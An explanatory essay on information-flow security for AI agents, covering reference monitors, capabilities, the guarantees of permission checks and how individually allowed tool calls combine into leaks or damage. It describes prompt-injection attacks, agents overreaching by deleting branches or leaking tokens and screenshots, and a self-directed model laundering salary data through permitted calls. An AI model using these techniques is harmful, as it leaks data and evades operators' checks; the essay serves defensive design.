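# Information-flow security for AI agents that can do harm with permitted actions

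## How an agent can do harm with allowed actions

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads messages, requests actions such as opening a file or sending an email, and sees the results. The company that deploys the agent, its operator, usually limits it by deciding in advance which actions the software will carry out. Information-flow security also limits where data may go after the agent reads it. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary programs long before language models existed. It matters for agents because they can do harm using only permitted actions.

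Suppose a company asks its agent for an executive summary on pay. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public pay benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The operator allows all four actions, nobody attacks the company and no tool malfunctions. But the summary contains salary figures and some addresses on the list belong to outsiders, so the salaries leave the company. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking data through chains of tools, opens with this workflow.

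Much the same thing has happened in practice. Developers like to attach screenshots to proposed code changes, but GitHub's command-line interface, which agents use, offers no way to attach an image in a private repository. Coding agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the security firm Glow found more than 13,000 private screenshots exposed this way, some of them showing client and financial data. In 93% of cases the repository was under the developer's own username rather than the company's account. Glow sells security products and has a reason to publicise such findings, but the mechanism is easy to follow. One agent wrote that it used a public repository because reviewers had to see the pictures and GitHub would not display them from a private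 one.

### The agent loop, and who decides what

A tool is an operation that the software around the model lets it use. A tool call is a request to run a tool with chosen arguments, such as `send_email(recipient, text)`. In the salary task, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. **Message.** The user writes the task. The operator has already written standing instructions and a description of each tool. So people decide what the agent is for.
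2. **Model query.** The application, meaning the operator's software, sends the model the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. The application decides what the model gets to see.
3. **Requested call.** The model returns either a final answer in words or a structured request, for instance `read_file("salaries.xlsx")`. The choice of tool and of every argument comes from the model.
4. **Check.** The application compares the request with the operator's rules. In some products a person approves each call instead.
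5. **Execution.** The application runs the function, with credentials that it holds.
6. **Result.** The application adds the output to the conversation (the model's context) and queries the model again. Whoever wrote the spreadsheet or the web page decided what those new words say.

The loop stops when the model answers without requesting another call. Its third and fifth steps are easy to confuse because people say that "the agent sent an email", when the model only produced text that the application recognises as a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own". *ToolFence* (2026), another proposed defence, writes the same division as a formula in which the model proposes a set of calls *C*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, and a trusted controller executes only a subset *E*<sub>t</sub> ⊆ *C*<sub>t</sub>. A defence can therefore block a harmful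 call after the model proposes it and before the application executes it.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually learns of a call only after it has finished. A check inside the application is then too late to stop the call, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

A model query can itself leak data, because it sends the context to whoever hosts the model. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by the security vendor NordLayer, in which project instructions pointed a coding assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. The assistant opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and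 colleagues (2025) treat model queries as harmless by default and check only tool calls. This is reasonable if the operator trusts the model's host with everything the agent may read. If the operator does not, they note, a system can check queries too.

Sending one email can involve four parties: the user who asks for it, the model that chooses the action, the application that holds the credentials, and the mail service that delivers the message. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, conclude that a valid credential therefore establishes very little. The mail service can check whether the application is allowed to send email, but not whether the user wanted this email sent to these people.

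### The basic terms

The *permitted set* is all the tool calls, including their arguments, that the application will execute. Allowing `send_email` to any address creates a far larger permitted set than allowing it only to addresses inside the company, although the agent can send email in both cases. In the salary example, the message goes out because the permitted set includes sending email to the distribution list.

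A *trace* is the sequence of calls that an agent executes, with their arguments. The salary trace has four calls: `read_file`, `fetch_url`, `summarize` and `send_email`. An ordinary permission check establishes that each call *c*<sub>i</sub> in a trace *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> belongs to the permitted set *P*, but it doesn't check how the calls relate to one another.

A *source* is a place where data enters the agent, here the spreadsheet and the benchmark page. A *sink* is a place where data leaves the agent or takes effect, here the outgoing email. A function that deletes files or moves money is also a sink. An email account can be both a source and a sink, because it supplies text to the agent and sends the agent's replies.

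A *label* is a tag on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) and who may have influenced it (integrity). The spreadsheet might be labeled "readable by the pay team, written by the pay team", and the benchmark page "readable by anyone, written by strangers". Labels become useful when they follow the data, so that a summary of both documents is still labeled as readable only by the pay team and possibly influenced by strangers.

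In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in data the agent reads, and the model obeys it as an instruction. This can happen because the application, as Costa and colleagues describe, joins the whole conversation into a single string, including the user's request and any web page the agent has read. The application marks each message with its author's role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the model still has to infer which parts of the string are instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (deceiving the target with a plausible story) more than a crude command to ignore earlier instructions.

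*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) places the security consequence of a planted instruction at the point where the resulting call executes. The attack fails if no unauthorised call runs, even if the model is swayed by the instruction.

### Three versions of the adversary

Security engineers usually describe a defence by the adversary it must withstand. For agents, "adversary" needs a broader meaning, because the harmful choice may come from text written by an outsider, from a mistake, or from the model's own aims.

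**A model steered by planted text.** Suppose an outsider has planted a paragraph on the benchmark page, invisible to a casual reader, saying that reports using this data must attach the underlying salary table. The model complies, and the outsider has used its access for their own goal. Costa and colleagues assume that this attacker can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a message that arrives or a page that changes, but cannot alter the user's request or the operator's instructions, or directly see the model's queries and responses. These limited powers can be enough to leak private data. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes how researchers at the security firm Noma Labs got GitHub's own agent to read a private repository and paste its contents in public. They did this by writing a politely worded issue, a public comment that anyone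 can post on a software project.

**A model can err on trusted input.** In the first version of the salary example, every document is honest, but the model fails to notice that the list includes outsiders. Costa and colleagues acknowledge in their threat model that "even when all data is trusted, LLMs make mistakes" with similar consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a coding agent's safeguards, describes two kinds of mistake. In the first, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In the second, it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's incident log records one agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

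This kind of overreach appears to be systematic and common. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark covering eight privacy-sensitive domains to test whether agents retrieve more private data than a request calls for. All seven models tested did so by a significant margin. The specificity of the request predicted the severity better than any other factor examined. The setting that controls randomness in the model's output made little difference, which suggests that the excess is not just due to chance.

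**A model that pursues its own goal.** Suppose the model aims to leak the salary data, for some reason it acquired in training. It needs no planted text and makes no mistake. It can pick the distribution list because outsiders are on it, and word the summary so that a reader can work out individual salaries. Evidence for this adversary is thinner. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that it did not currently see such models in practice, though it tests for them. In October, India's computer emergency response team said that AI developers had disclosed cases in which models' actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" (The Indian Express, *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). That wording fits overreach and a model pursuing its own goal equally well, and the two can be very hard to tell apart from outside.

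A request for information that the US government published in the Federal Register (2026) uses slightly different categories: attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security. The last group includes models that satisfy the letter of their objective while defeating its purpose, a failure known as specification gaming. A backdoored model serves somebody else's goal, but for most practical purposes it belongs with the self-directed model, because the harmful aim is already inside the model when the task begins and it can do harm without reading a suspicious document.

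The steered model, the erring model and the model with its own goal all have to request tool calls, and the application executes only those on the permitted list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can cause anything an agent can do in response to a user's prompt. The rule extends to a model with its own goal, so an operator who allows email to the distribution list allows it in all three cases.

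A model that makes mistakes occasionally produces a harmful sequence of allowed actions by accident. An attacker wants a specific sequence but has to bring it about through text written before the agent encounters it. A model with its own goal sees the whole context and can look for any allowed sequence that serves the goal, which makes it the hardest of the three to plan for. A defence can therefore work well against planted text and much less well against such a model.

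### Was it allowed, and was it acceptable?

An operator reviewing the salary trace needs to find out whether each call was allowed, whether each data flow was allowed, and whether the outcome was acceptable. In the original story, every call was allowed, but the outcome was bad. If the company prohibits sharing salaries outside the company, the flow from the spreadsheet to outside readers was not allowed.

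Suppose instead that the distribution list contains only members of the pay team, who may all read the spreadsheet, but the model mistakes monthly figures for annual ones. The summary reports that pay is a twelfth of its actual level, and management acts on it. The outcome is bad even though every call and data flow was allowed. Wiping a folder can also do harm without revealing a secret to anyone, so a rule about who may read what would not prevent it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an in-house AI coding tool at Amazon caused at least two outages by making erroneous changes, including deleting an entire coding environment.

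Rules can also block actions that would do no harm. Suppose the email to the outsiders says only that the company's pay is close to the market median. That sentence derives from the salaries, so a strict rule on derived data forbids it, even though the company might be glad to publish it. Or suppose the user wants to send only the public benchmarks to an outside accountant whose address is not on the operator's list. The application refuses the call, even though it would have exposed nothing confidential.

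The three questions also require different information. The application needs the request and the operator's list to decide whether a call was allowed. To decide whether a flow was allowed, it also needs to know where the data in the request came from, which requires correct labels on the sources. Whether the outcome was acceptable may depend on facts that are not in the request, the list or the labels. Anyone who knows roughly what the company pays would notice the monthly-for-annual mistake, but software that has only the file's read permissions can't detect it.

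## What a permission check guarantees

Of the three questions about the salary trace, software can answer "was each call allowed?" most reliably, because it only has to compare a request with a list. This comparison supports an exact guarantee about what an agent can do, even if the model is hostile. The guarantee is narrower than "the agent is safe", and inferring safety from it requires a false premise.

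### The reference monitor

Security engineers call a component that makes this comparison a *reference monitor*. It checks each request a program makes to use a resource against a policy before the request takes effect. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. In an agent, the model is the program under control, and the monitor checks each call the model requests before the application executes it.

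*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles that engineers still apply to such monitors. One of them, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object. A monitor that checks `send_email` but ignores a general-purpose command line doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent can send email from the command line.

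Such a route is easy to overlook. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the salary example, `fetch_url` is one of them. An agent that fetches a page whose address ends in `?median=61400` reveals the figure to the site's owner. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the controlled program must have no way to alter the monitor. An agent allowed to edit the file containing its own permission rules violates this condition.

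Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults*, the operator lists what the agent may do and the monitor refuses everything else. They recommend this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the operator forgets to list a harmless call, a user soon complains, whereas a harmful call missing from a list of forbidden calls may go unnoticed until the agent makes it.

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the privileges it needs for its job. The salary agent never needs to delete files, so the operator should leave deletion off its list. Saltzer and Schroeder claim only that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The remaining privileges can still do harm. They also warn that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that nobody can logically defeat, may create false confidence in the whole system.

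### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A monitor needs a record of who may do what. Many systems attach a list of authorised users to each object. The alternative is a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy explains why the difference matters, using a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

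Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

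The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request came from the compiler. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which of them a request relied on. He goes through the obvious repairs:

- The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there.
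- It could refuse everything in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want output in that directory.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, and then found that some programs needed more than two.

With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output gives it a ticket for the file that should receive that output. Each ticket identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user without a ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write to it, because supplying the file's name is no longer enough.

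*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities as a remedy for confused deputies among AI agents. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a working version in which the agent acts by writing small programs. Those programs can open a file only through a `Path`, an unforgeable token for one part of the file system. The text "/etc/passwd" is not a `Path`, so a type checker rejects any program that tries to open that file by name before it can run. If a planted instruction names a secret file outside the parts of the file system for which the agent has a `Path`, the agent can't open it.

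The salary agent needs a ticket for the spreadsheet and another for the distribution list, and the operator has deliberately given it both. Hardy's cure works because a programmer wrote the compiler to always use one ticket for statistics and the other for debugging output. The agent has no such code. Instead, the model chooses at each turn which ticket to use and what text to send with it, possibly after reading a web page written by strangers. It can use both tickets as intended and still mail out the salaries. Capabilities still prevent it from sending mail to addresses for which it has no ticket.

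*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, meaning rules about who may influence what. For the salary agent, such a rule would address whether a stranger's web page may influence the choice of recipient.

### The exact guarantee

Let *A* be the permitted set (*P* in the earlier definition), and let *A*\* be the set of all finite sequences of members of *A*, in any order and with any repeats. If *A* contains one call that reads the spreadsheet and one that emails the list, then *A*\* includes reading then emailing, emailing then reading, emailing a thousand times, and doing nothing.

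A trace starts empty, and the empty sequence is in *A*\*. The monitor allows each call only if it is in *A*. So a fixed list of permitted calls guarantees that every trace *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> the agent executes lies in *A*\*, but nothing more.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a version for agents, which they call the security of the command gate. The model proposes an action from a finite vocabulary, with parameters of fixed types. A function σ, written in ordinary code with no language model in it, takes the action, the parameters and the context (such as the user's identity) as input and returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call. Their theorem is that if σ is deterministic and correct, and the system applies it to every call, no sequence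 of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside the vocabulary, or one for which σ(*a*, *params*, *ctx*) = deny.

The conclusion follows almost at once from the conditions. It is useful because it covers every possible sequence of model outputs, so it holds whether an outsider has steered the model, the model has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can't give such a guarantee, because an attacker always has some chance of fooling a model that must tell instructions from data in a single stream of text, and one success may be enough to leak a password.

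These conditions are hard to meet. The operator has to trust the code that parses proposals, the policy engine and the adapters. An adapter that sends the email to more addresses than the policy intended would do harm even if the model behaved perfectly. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for such a system, including making each decision in less than 50 milliseconds and blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but they don't report meeting them.

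The paper's theorem covers *authorisation security*, which means that the system never executes an action the policy denies. The design does not provide *overall safety*, which means preventing all harmful outcomes, including those that come from authorised actions. The paper gives an example: "A user authorized to send emails can still send harmful content."

### The step from permission to safety

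Someone who concludes from a permission check that an agent is safe needs an argument along these lines:

1. The monitor checks every call before it runs.
2. The monitor lets through only calls in *A*.
3. Each call in *A* is acceptable by itself.
4. A sequence of acceptable calls is acceptable.
5. Therefore every trace the agent executes is acceptable.

Good engineering can make the claims about the monitor true, and an operator can try to make each call acceptable by reviewing the list. But the premise about sequences is false. The company was willing to let its agent read the salary spreadsheet and email the distribution list, but not to let it email the salary data to that distribution list.

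Even a careful operator could not have excluded the email from *A* because its text contained salaries, since the monitor cannot identify a salary from the text alone. The figure "61,400" could have come from the spreadsheet or from the public benchmark page, and the request to send it looks the same in both cases.

A sequence of calls can also do harm when each call is acceptable by itself. For example, if a folder has one backup, deleting either copy is harmless while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both destroys the data. The premise about sequences is therefore false even if the operator judges single calls perfectly.

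The argument can be repaired. Let *H* be the set of harmful traces. A permission check makes the agent safe, whatever the model does, exactly when

*A*\* ∩ *H* = ∅,

that is, when no sequence of permitted calls is harmful. If even one harmful sequence remains, the monitor will let it through, and safety then depends on the model never requesting it. *H* can also change while *A* stays the same. If somebody adds an outsider to the distribution list on Tuesday, a trace that was harmless on Monday becomes harmful.

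There are too many sequences of calls for the operator to examine them all. Twenty tools with ten possible argument values each give 200 calls, and 200<sup>5</sup> = 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> sequences of length five. A reviewer who judged one every second would need about ten thousand years. A computer that judged a million every second would finish in under four days, but it would need more than three billion years for the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of length ten. Real tools can allow far more calls than this, since `send_email` accepts any text.

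So nobody can check the sequences one at a time, but it may still be possible to reason about all of them together. For example, if *A* contains no call that sends, changes or deletes anything, a short argument shows that the agent can't leak or destroy a file.

### Shrinking the permitted set

An obvious response is to keep removing calls from *A* until no harmful sequence is left. In principle, this always works against harm that the agent's calls cause, because an agent that can make no calls causes no such harm. However, removing calls may also leave the agent unable to do some of its tasks. In the salary example, the operator has at least three ways to stop salary data from reaching outsiders.

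| Change to *A* | Why the salaries stay inside | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove access to the salary spreadsheet | The agent never has the figures | Everything that involves the company's own pay |
| Remove `send_email` and `fetch_url` | The agent has no way to send anything out | The emailed summary, the comparison with current benchmarks, all ordinary correspondence |
| Limit `send_email` to the pay team and `fetch_url` to one fixed benchmark address | Only people who may read the spreadsheet receive the agent's text | The summary for the distribution list, sending public benchmarks to the outside accountant, telling outsiders that pay is close to the market median |

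Limiting the addresses is the most sensible of these, and for some companies it would be enough. But it blocks the summary the company wanted sent to the distribution list, even if the summary contains nothing confidential. Emailing the accountant is dangerous only after the agent has read the salaries, but a fixed list can't take into account what the agent has read, so the operator has to block the email in every run, including harmless ones. Schneider makes the same point about policies in general. Enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it may forbid runs that the looser one allows, and the strictest policy forbids every run.

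The operator could instead use two agents, one that reads salaries but can't write to outsiders and one that writes to outsiders but can't read salaries. The accountant then gets the benchmarks. Nobody gets the sentence about the market median, because that task needs both permissions. (Fitting permissions to each task takes this idea further.)

The two agents also must not share memory. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that serves a research group and saves one scientist's preferred crystallography methods in shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the notes and reveals unpublished work.

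Zhou and colleagues give an example where shrinking the set does work. A programmer wants an agent to compile bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can write an invented entry straight to the file. So the programmer removes general file writing and supplies a tool that fetches an entry from DBLP and writes it to the file in one step. Every entry in every possible trace then comes from DBLP. But the agent can no longer run code over the search results, so to find the earliest paper on a subject, the model has to read the entries one by one.

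Developers can put a safe sequence of actions inside a single tool. For example, a company could build a tool that reads the pay spreadsheet, writes a standard summary and sends it to the pay team. This works well for a monthly task, but it doesn't help with requests that nobody foresaw, and handling those is much of the reason for using a language model.

### Permissions that change

So far *A* has stayed fixed while the agent works, but some calls change permissions, such as sharing a folder or adding a member to a group. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a certain file. This requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the file's access list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

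Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. They represent a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table. It can add or remove rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right *leaks* when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. Their "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands from a given starting table leaks a given right.

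Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represent each cell of the tape by a subject and record the cell's symbol as a right the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. They then write commands that change the table exactly as the machine would change its tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, none can tell whether an arbitrary right will leak.

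The answer is more encouraging for restricted systems:

- If each command performs only one operation on the table, an algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
- If no command can create subjects or objects, an algorithm exists, but it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.
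- Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a particular system in 1976 for which the time grows only in proportion to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected errors in the 1976 paper. For example, its proof for systems with single-operation commands ignored commands that delete rights, but these can affect whether a leak occurs. They also found the paper's definition of a leak odd, because it counts a right that someone removes and then restores. They preferred to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, and showed that no algorithm can answer that for every system either.

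Harrison and colleagues cautioned that the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all systems, and that a particular system can still be proved safe. For the salary agent the proof is trivial, since none of its four calls changes anyone's permissions. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can grant access to others or create further agents with their own rights.

It also concerns rights, whereas the company was worried about data. When the agent emails the salaries, no outsider gains the right to open the spreadsheet, and the table of permissions doesn't change. An operator could therefore prove that no right will ever leak, and the agent could still send the salaries to an outsider.

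### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

The simplest monitor checks each call against a fixed list. A monitor can also remember what has happened so far. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps as they occur and stopping the program when the next step would break the policy.

Such a monitor can observe only the past steps of a single run. Schneider derives three requirements from this. First, the policy must judge each run by itself, so that a set of runs *R* satisfies it exactly when every run *r* in *R* passes some test *p*(*r*). Second, if the beginning of a run fails the test, every continuation must fail too, because the monitor can't use later steps to make its decision. Third, any run that fails must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these requirements are called *safety properties*, rules that some "bad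 thing" never happens.

Access control qualifies, since the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. So does Schneider's example of a rule that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sends in the second. It would have stopped the salary email, but it would let the agent send public benchmarks to the accountant if the agent had not read a file first. A monitor with memory can therefore allow far fewer traces than *A*\* without removing any call from the list. The rule is crude, however, because reading even a harmless file, such as a lunch menu, prevents the agent from sending any messages afterwards.

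A monitor can't enforce every policy. It can't guarantee that something good eventually happens, because at every moment it might still happen later. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent a shop's software from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the software deliver them.

Schneider also showed that information flow is outside the class, which matters more here. Imagine that the salary agent sends an outsider the words "nothing to report". If it would have sent those words whatever the spreadsheet contained, they reveal nothing about pay. If it would have written something else after a pay rise, they reveal that there was none. The two cases look identical to a monitor, which sees only the run that took place. The difference lies in the runs that did not take place. (Computer scientists make this comparison between runs precise with a property called noninterference.)

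A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule also blocks runs that would have leaked nothing.

Schneider's monitors respond to a violation by stopping the program. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker study monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert new ones. An agent's software might respond more like these monitors. It could suppress one email and let the agent carry on, or insert a request for a person's approval before the email goes out.

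### Does Turing completeness defeat permission checks?

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from undecidability. They argue that an agent with external memory and recursive tool use is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Predicting whether it will take some sensitive action is then as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in general. They conclude that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible" and that static permissions can't govern agents.

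The proof uses an agent instructed to ignore everything it reads, simulate a given Turing machine, and execute a restricted action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if the machine halts. A perfect verifier could tell in advance whether any such agent is safe, which would solve the halting problem, so no perfect verifier can exist.

This is fine as a statement about prediction, if we ignore that real agents have limited memory and don't follow instructions perfectly, but it poses no difficulty for a monitor. Suppose DELETE_ROOT is not on the permitted list. Either the simulated machine never halts and the agent never requests the deletion, or the machine halts, the agent makes the request, and the monitor refuses it. Either way, the deletion doesn't happen, and we can know this without knowing whether the machine halts. The two results are compatible because the property that Shi and colleagues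 prove undecidable concerns the actions an agent will *generate*, while the command-gate theorem concerns the actions the system will *execute*.

They also consider checks that take account of the current context. They object that a harmless-looking command to list files may prepare for one that erases the disk, and that the system would have to simulate the agent's whole future to foresee this. But the monitor can allow the listing and refuse the erasure when the agent requests it, so it doesn't have to foresee the erasure.

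The claim about quantifying risk is also too strong. No method can predict every agent, but an operator can test a particular agent many times and estimate how often it does harm. The operator can also set an upper bound on the damage by working out what the worst trace in *A*\* would do. Shi and colleagues themselves propose dividing a trust score for the agent by a destructiveness score for the requested action, and allowing the action if the result is high enough. This requires someone to quantify the risk before the action runs.

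Bhattarai and Vu are more careful about undecidability. They concede that deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe runs into undecidable problems, and they claim only that their gate enforces the policies people write for it.

One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows a real weakness in permission checks. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A list of permitted actions that includes reading email allows both. This would be a problem even if agents were not Turing complete, because both uses can consist of the same permitted calls.

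## How allowed calls combine into harm

Calls that are acceptable one at a time can combine into harm in at least four ways. An agent can move restricted data to where outsiders can read it, change a setting so that a later call has a different effect, repeat a small action until the total does damage, or combine facts that reveal a secret only when put together.

### Carrying restricted data to an open sink

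Suppose a company's agent can read the directors' files, write in a notebook and publish that notebook on the company website. The operator allows publishing because the notebook normally holds drafts for the site. A director asks the agent to tidy up the material on next year's plans and put the drafts online, and it makes three calls:

`read_file("merger.docx")` → `append_note("drafts", text)` → `publish_note("drafts")`

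Suppose an agent copies a confidential memo about a merger into a notebook, then publishes the notebook. The company restricted the memo to directors, but the notebook has its own permissions, so the restriction doesn't apply to the copied text. The publish request contains only the name of a notebook that the agent may publish, so checking that request alone wouldn't reveal that it makes the memo public.

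Jiang and colleagues call this *permission laundering*, in which restricted data reaches a forbidden sink through a chain of individually allowed calls. The agent may copy the data exactly, mix it with other data or rewrite it on the way, as it did with the salary summary. An agent can launder data just by following instructions too literally, although the term suggests that somebody wants to hide where the data came from.

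Data can also travel in the opposite direction, from a stranger to an operation that should accept only trusted input. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's program on the user's machine.

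### Changing what a later call does

In another case, the agent makes two calls:

`share_folder("Reports", "anyone with the link")` → `save_file("Reports/pay.xlsx")`

The folder contains only brochures the company has already published when the agent shares it. The agent then saves the spreadsheet to that folder, which it uses every day. If the agent had saved the spreadsheet first, a check on the sharing call could have found it in the folder. Because the sharing comes first, the monitor needs the folder's current sharing setting to detect a problem with the save.

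The spreadsheet went to its usual folder without passing through a chain of tools. But the earlier call had turned `save_file` into a way to publish files, so the operator's list of sinks was out of date.

Earlier calls can also make later ones destructive, as when an agent deletes a file and then its only backup. Similarly, a previously safe call to `run("update.py")` may become dangerous if the agent rewrites the file.

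### Adding up small amounts

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £50 each without approval. The payment service is slow to confirm a £50 refund, so the agent assumes it failed and tries again. After 400 attempts, the shop has paid out £20,000. If one call can move at most *m* pounds, *k* calls can move up to *km*, and a fixed list of permitted calls puts no limit on *k*. An attacker could steal the same amount by planting text that tells the agent to split it into £50 refunds.

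The same problem arises with things other than money. One email to a customer may be welcome, but ten thousand are spam. If a tool returns one customer record per call, an agent that calls it often enough will get the whole database.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, list 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One group of threats includes trapping an agent in a loop that uses up resources, and they recommend quotas against it. (Enforcing a limit on a total requires a monitor that keeps count.)

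### Putting harmless facts together

Suppose a company is happy to disclose the average pay of its teams. In March, its agent tells an outsider that a team of five earns £60,000 on average. In April, after Priya has left, the agent tells the same person that the remaining four earn £55,000 on average. If nobody else's pay has changed, Priya earned

5 × £60,000 − 4 × £55,000 = £80,000.

Neither average reveals anyone's salary by itself. Limiting the number of messages would not help much, because two averages for nearly the same team are enough to reveal a salary, while the agent could give out averages for a hundred unrelated teams without revealing one. To catch this, a monitor would have to track what the recipient already knows, including facts from elsewhere, such as a public post about Priya's departure.

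Shen and colleagues use the term "privacy inversion" for deriving private facts from individually innocuous sources. They recommend monitoring data flows for the category of threats that includes it. Monitoring could help with the averages, since they derive from confidential salaries. It is less promising when all the sources are public. An agent might work out where someone lives from their jogging routes, a photograph of their front door and a local news story. If anyone may read all three, their confidentiality labels would not cause a monitor to flag the inference.

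### How many applications have such chains

Wu and colleagues built a program, also called ChainFuzzer, to search for dangerous chains in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. It works backwards from the harm:

1. It scans the tools' code for dangerous operations, such as running a command or querying a database, and keeps the tools whose input can affect such an operation. There were 199.
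2. It looks for other tools that could supply that input. One tool's output may fit another's input directly, or one tool may save something that another later reads. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would use, which left 2,388.
3. It writes a request for each chain and revises it until the agent, running on GPT-5.1, follows the chain five times in a row. This produced 2,213 working requests.
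4. It introduces hostile input and checks whether that input affects the dangerous operation at the end.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool and 63 needed only one. When Wu and colleagues removed the step that builds chains, the program found only 63 vulnerabilities, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of the 365. Jiang and colleagues cite the study as reporting 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities, but that total includes the 63 that needed only one tool.

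The study is weaker evidence about how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because ChainFuzzer generated its requests to lead the agent along particular chains. In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile input came from the user, which matters a lot to a company that offers an agent to the public but much less to somebody running one on their own laptop. In the other 140, it came from a source such as a web page. Wu and colleagues also looked only for untrusted input reaching dangerous operations, so their numbers don't measure how many applications would publish the merger memo.

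Since there were more vulnerabilities than dangerous tools, some chains must have ended at the same tool. Developers may therefore be able to close several chains by restricting one tool. For example, Wu and colleagues suggest that a tool that accepts any command should instead accept only a fixed template with checked arguments.

*STAC* (2025) reports that sequences of calls that each looked harmless ended in a harmful action 91.2% of the time on average, across 483 cases and eight agents.

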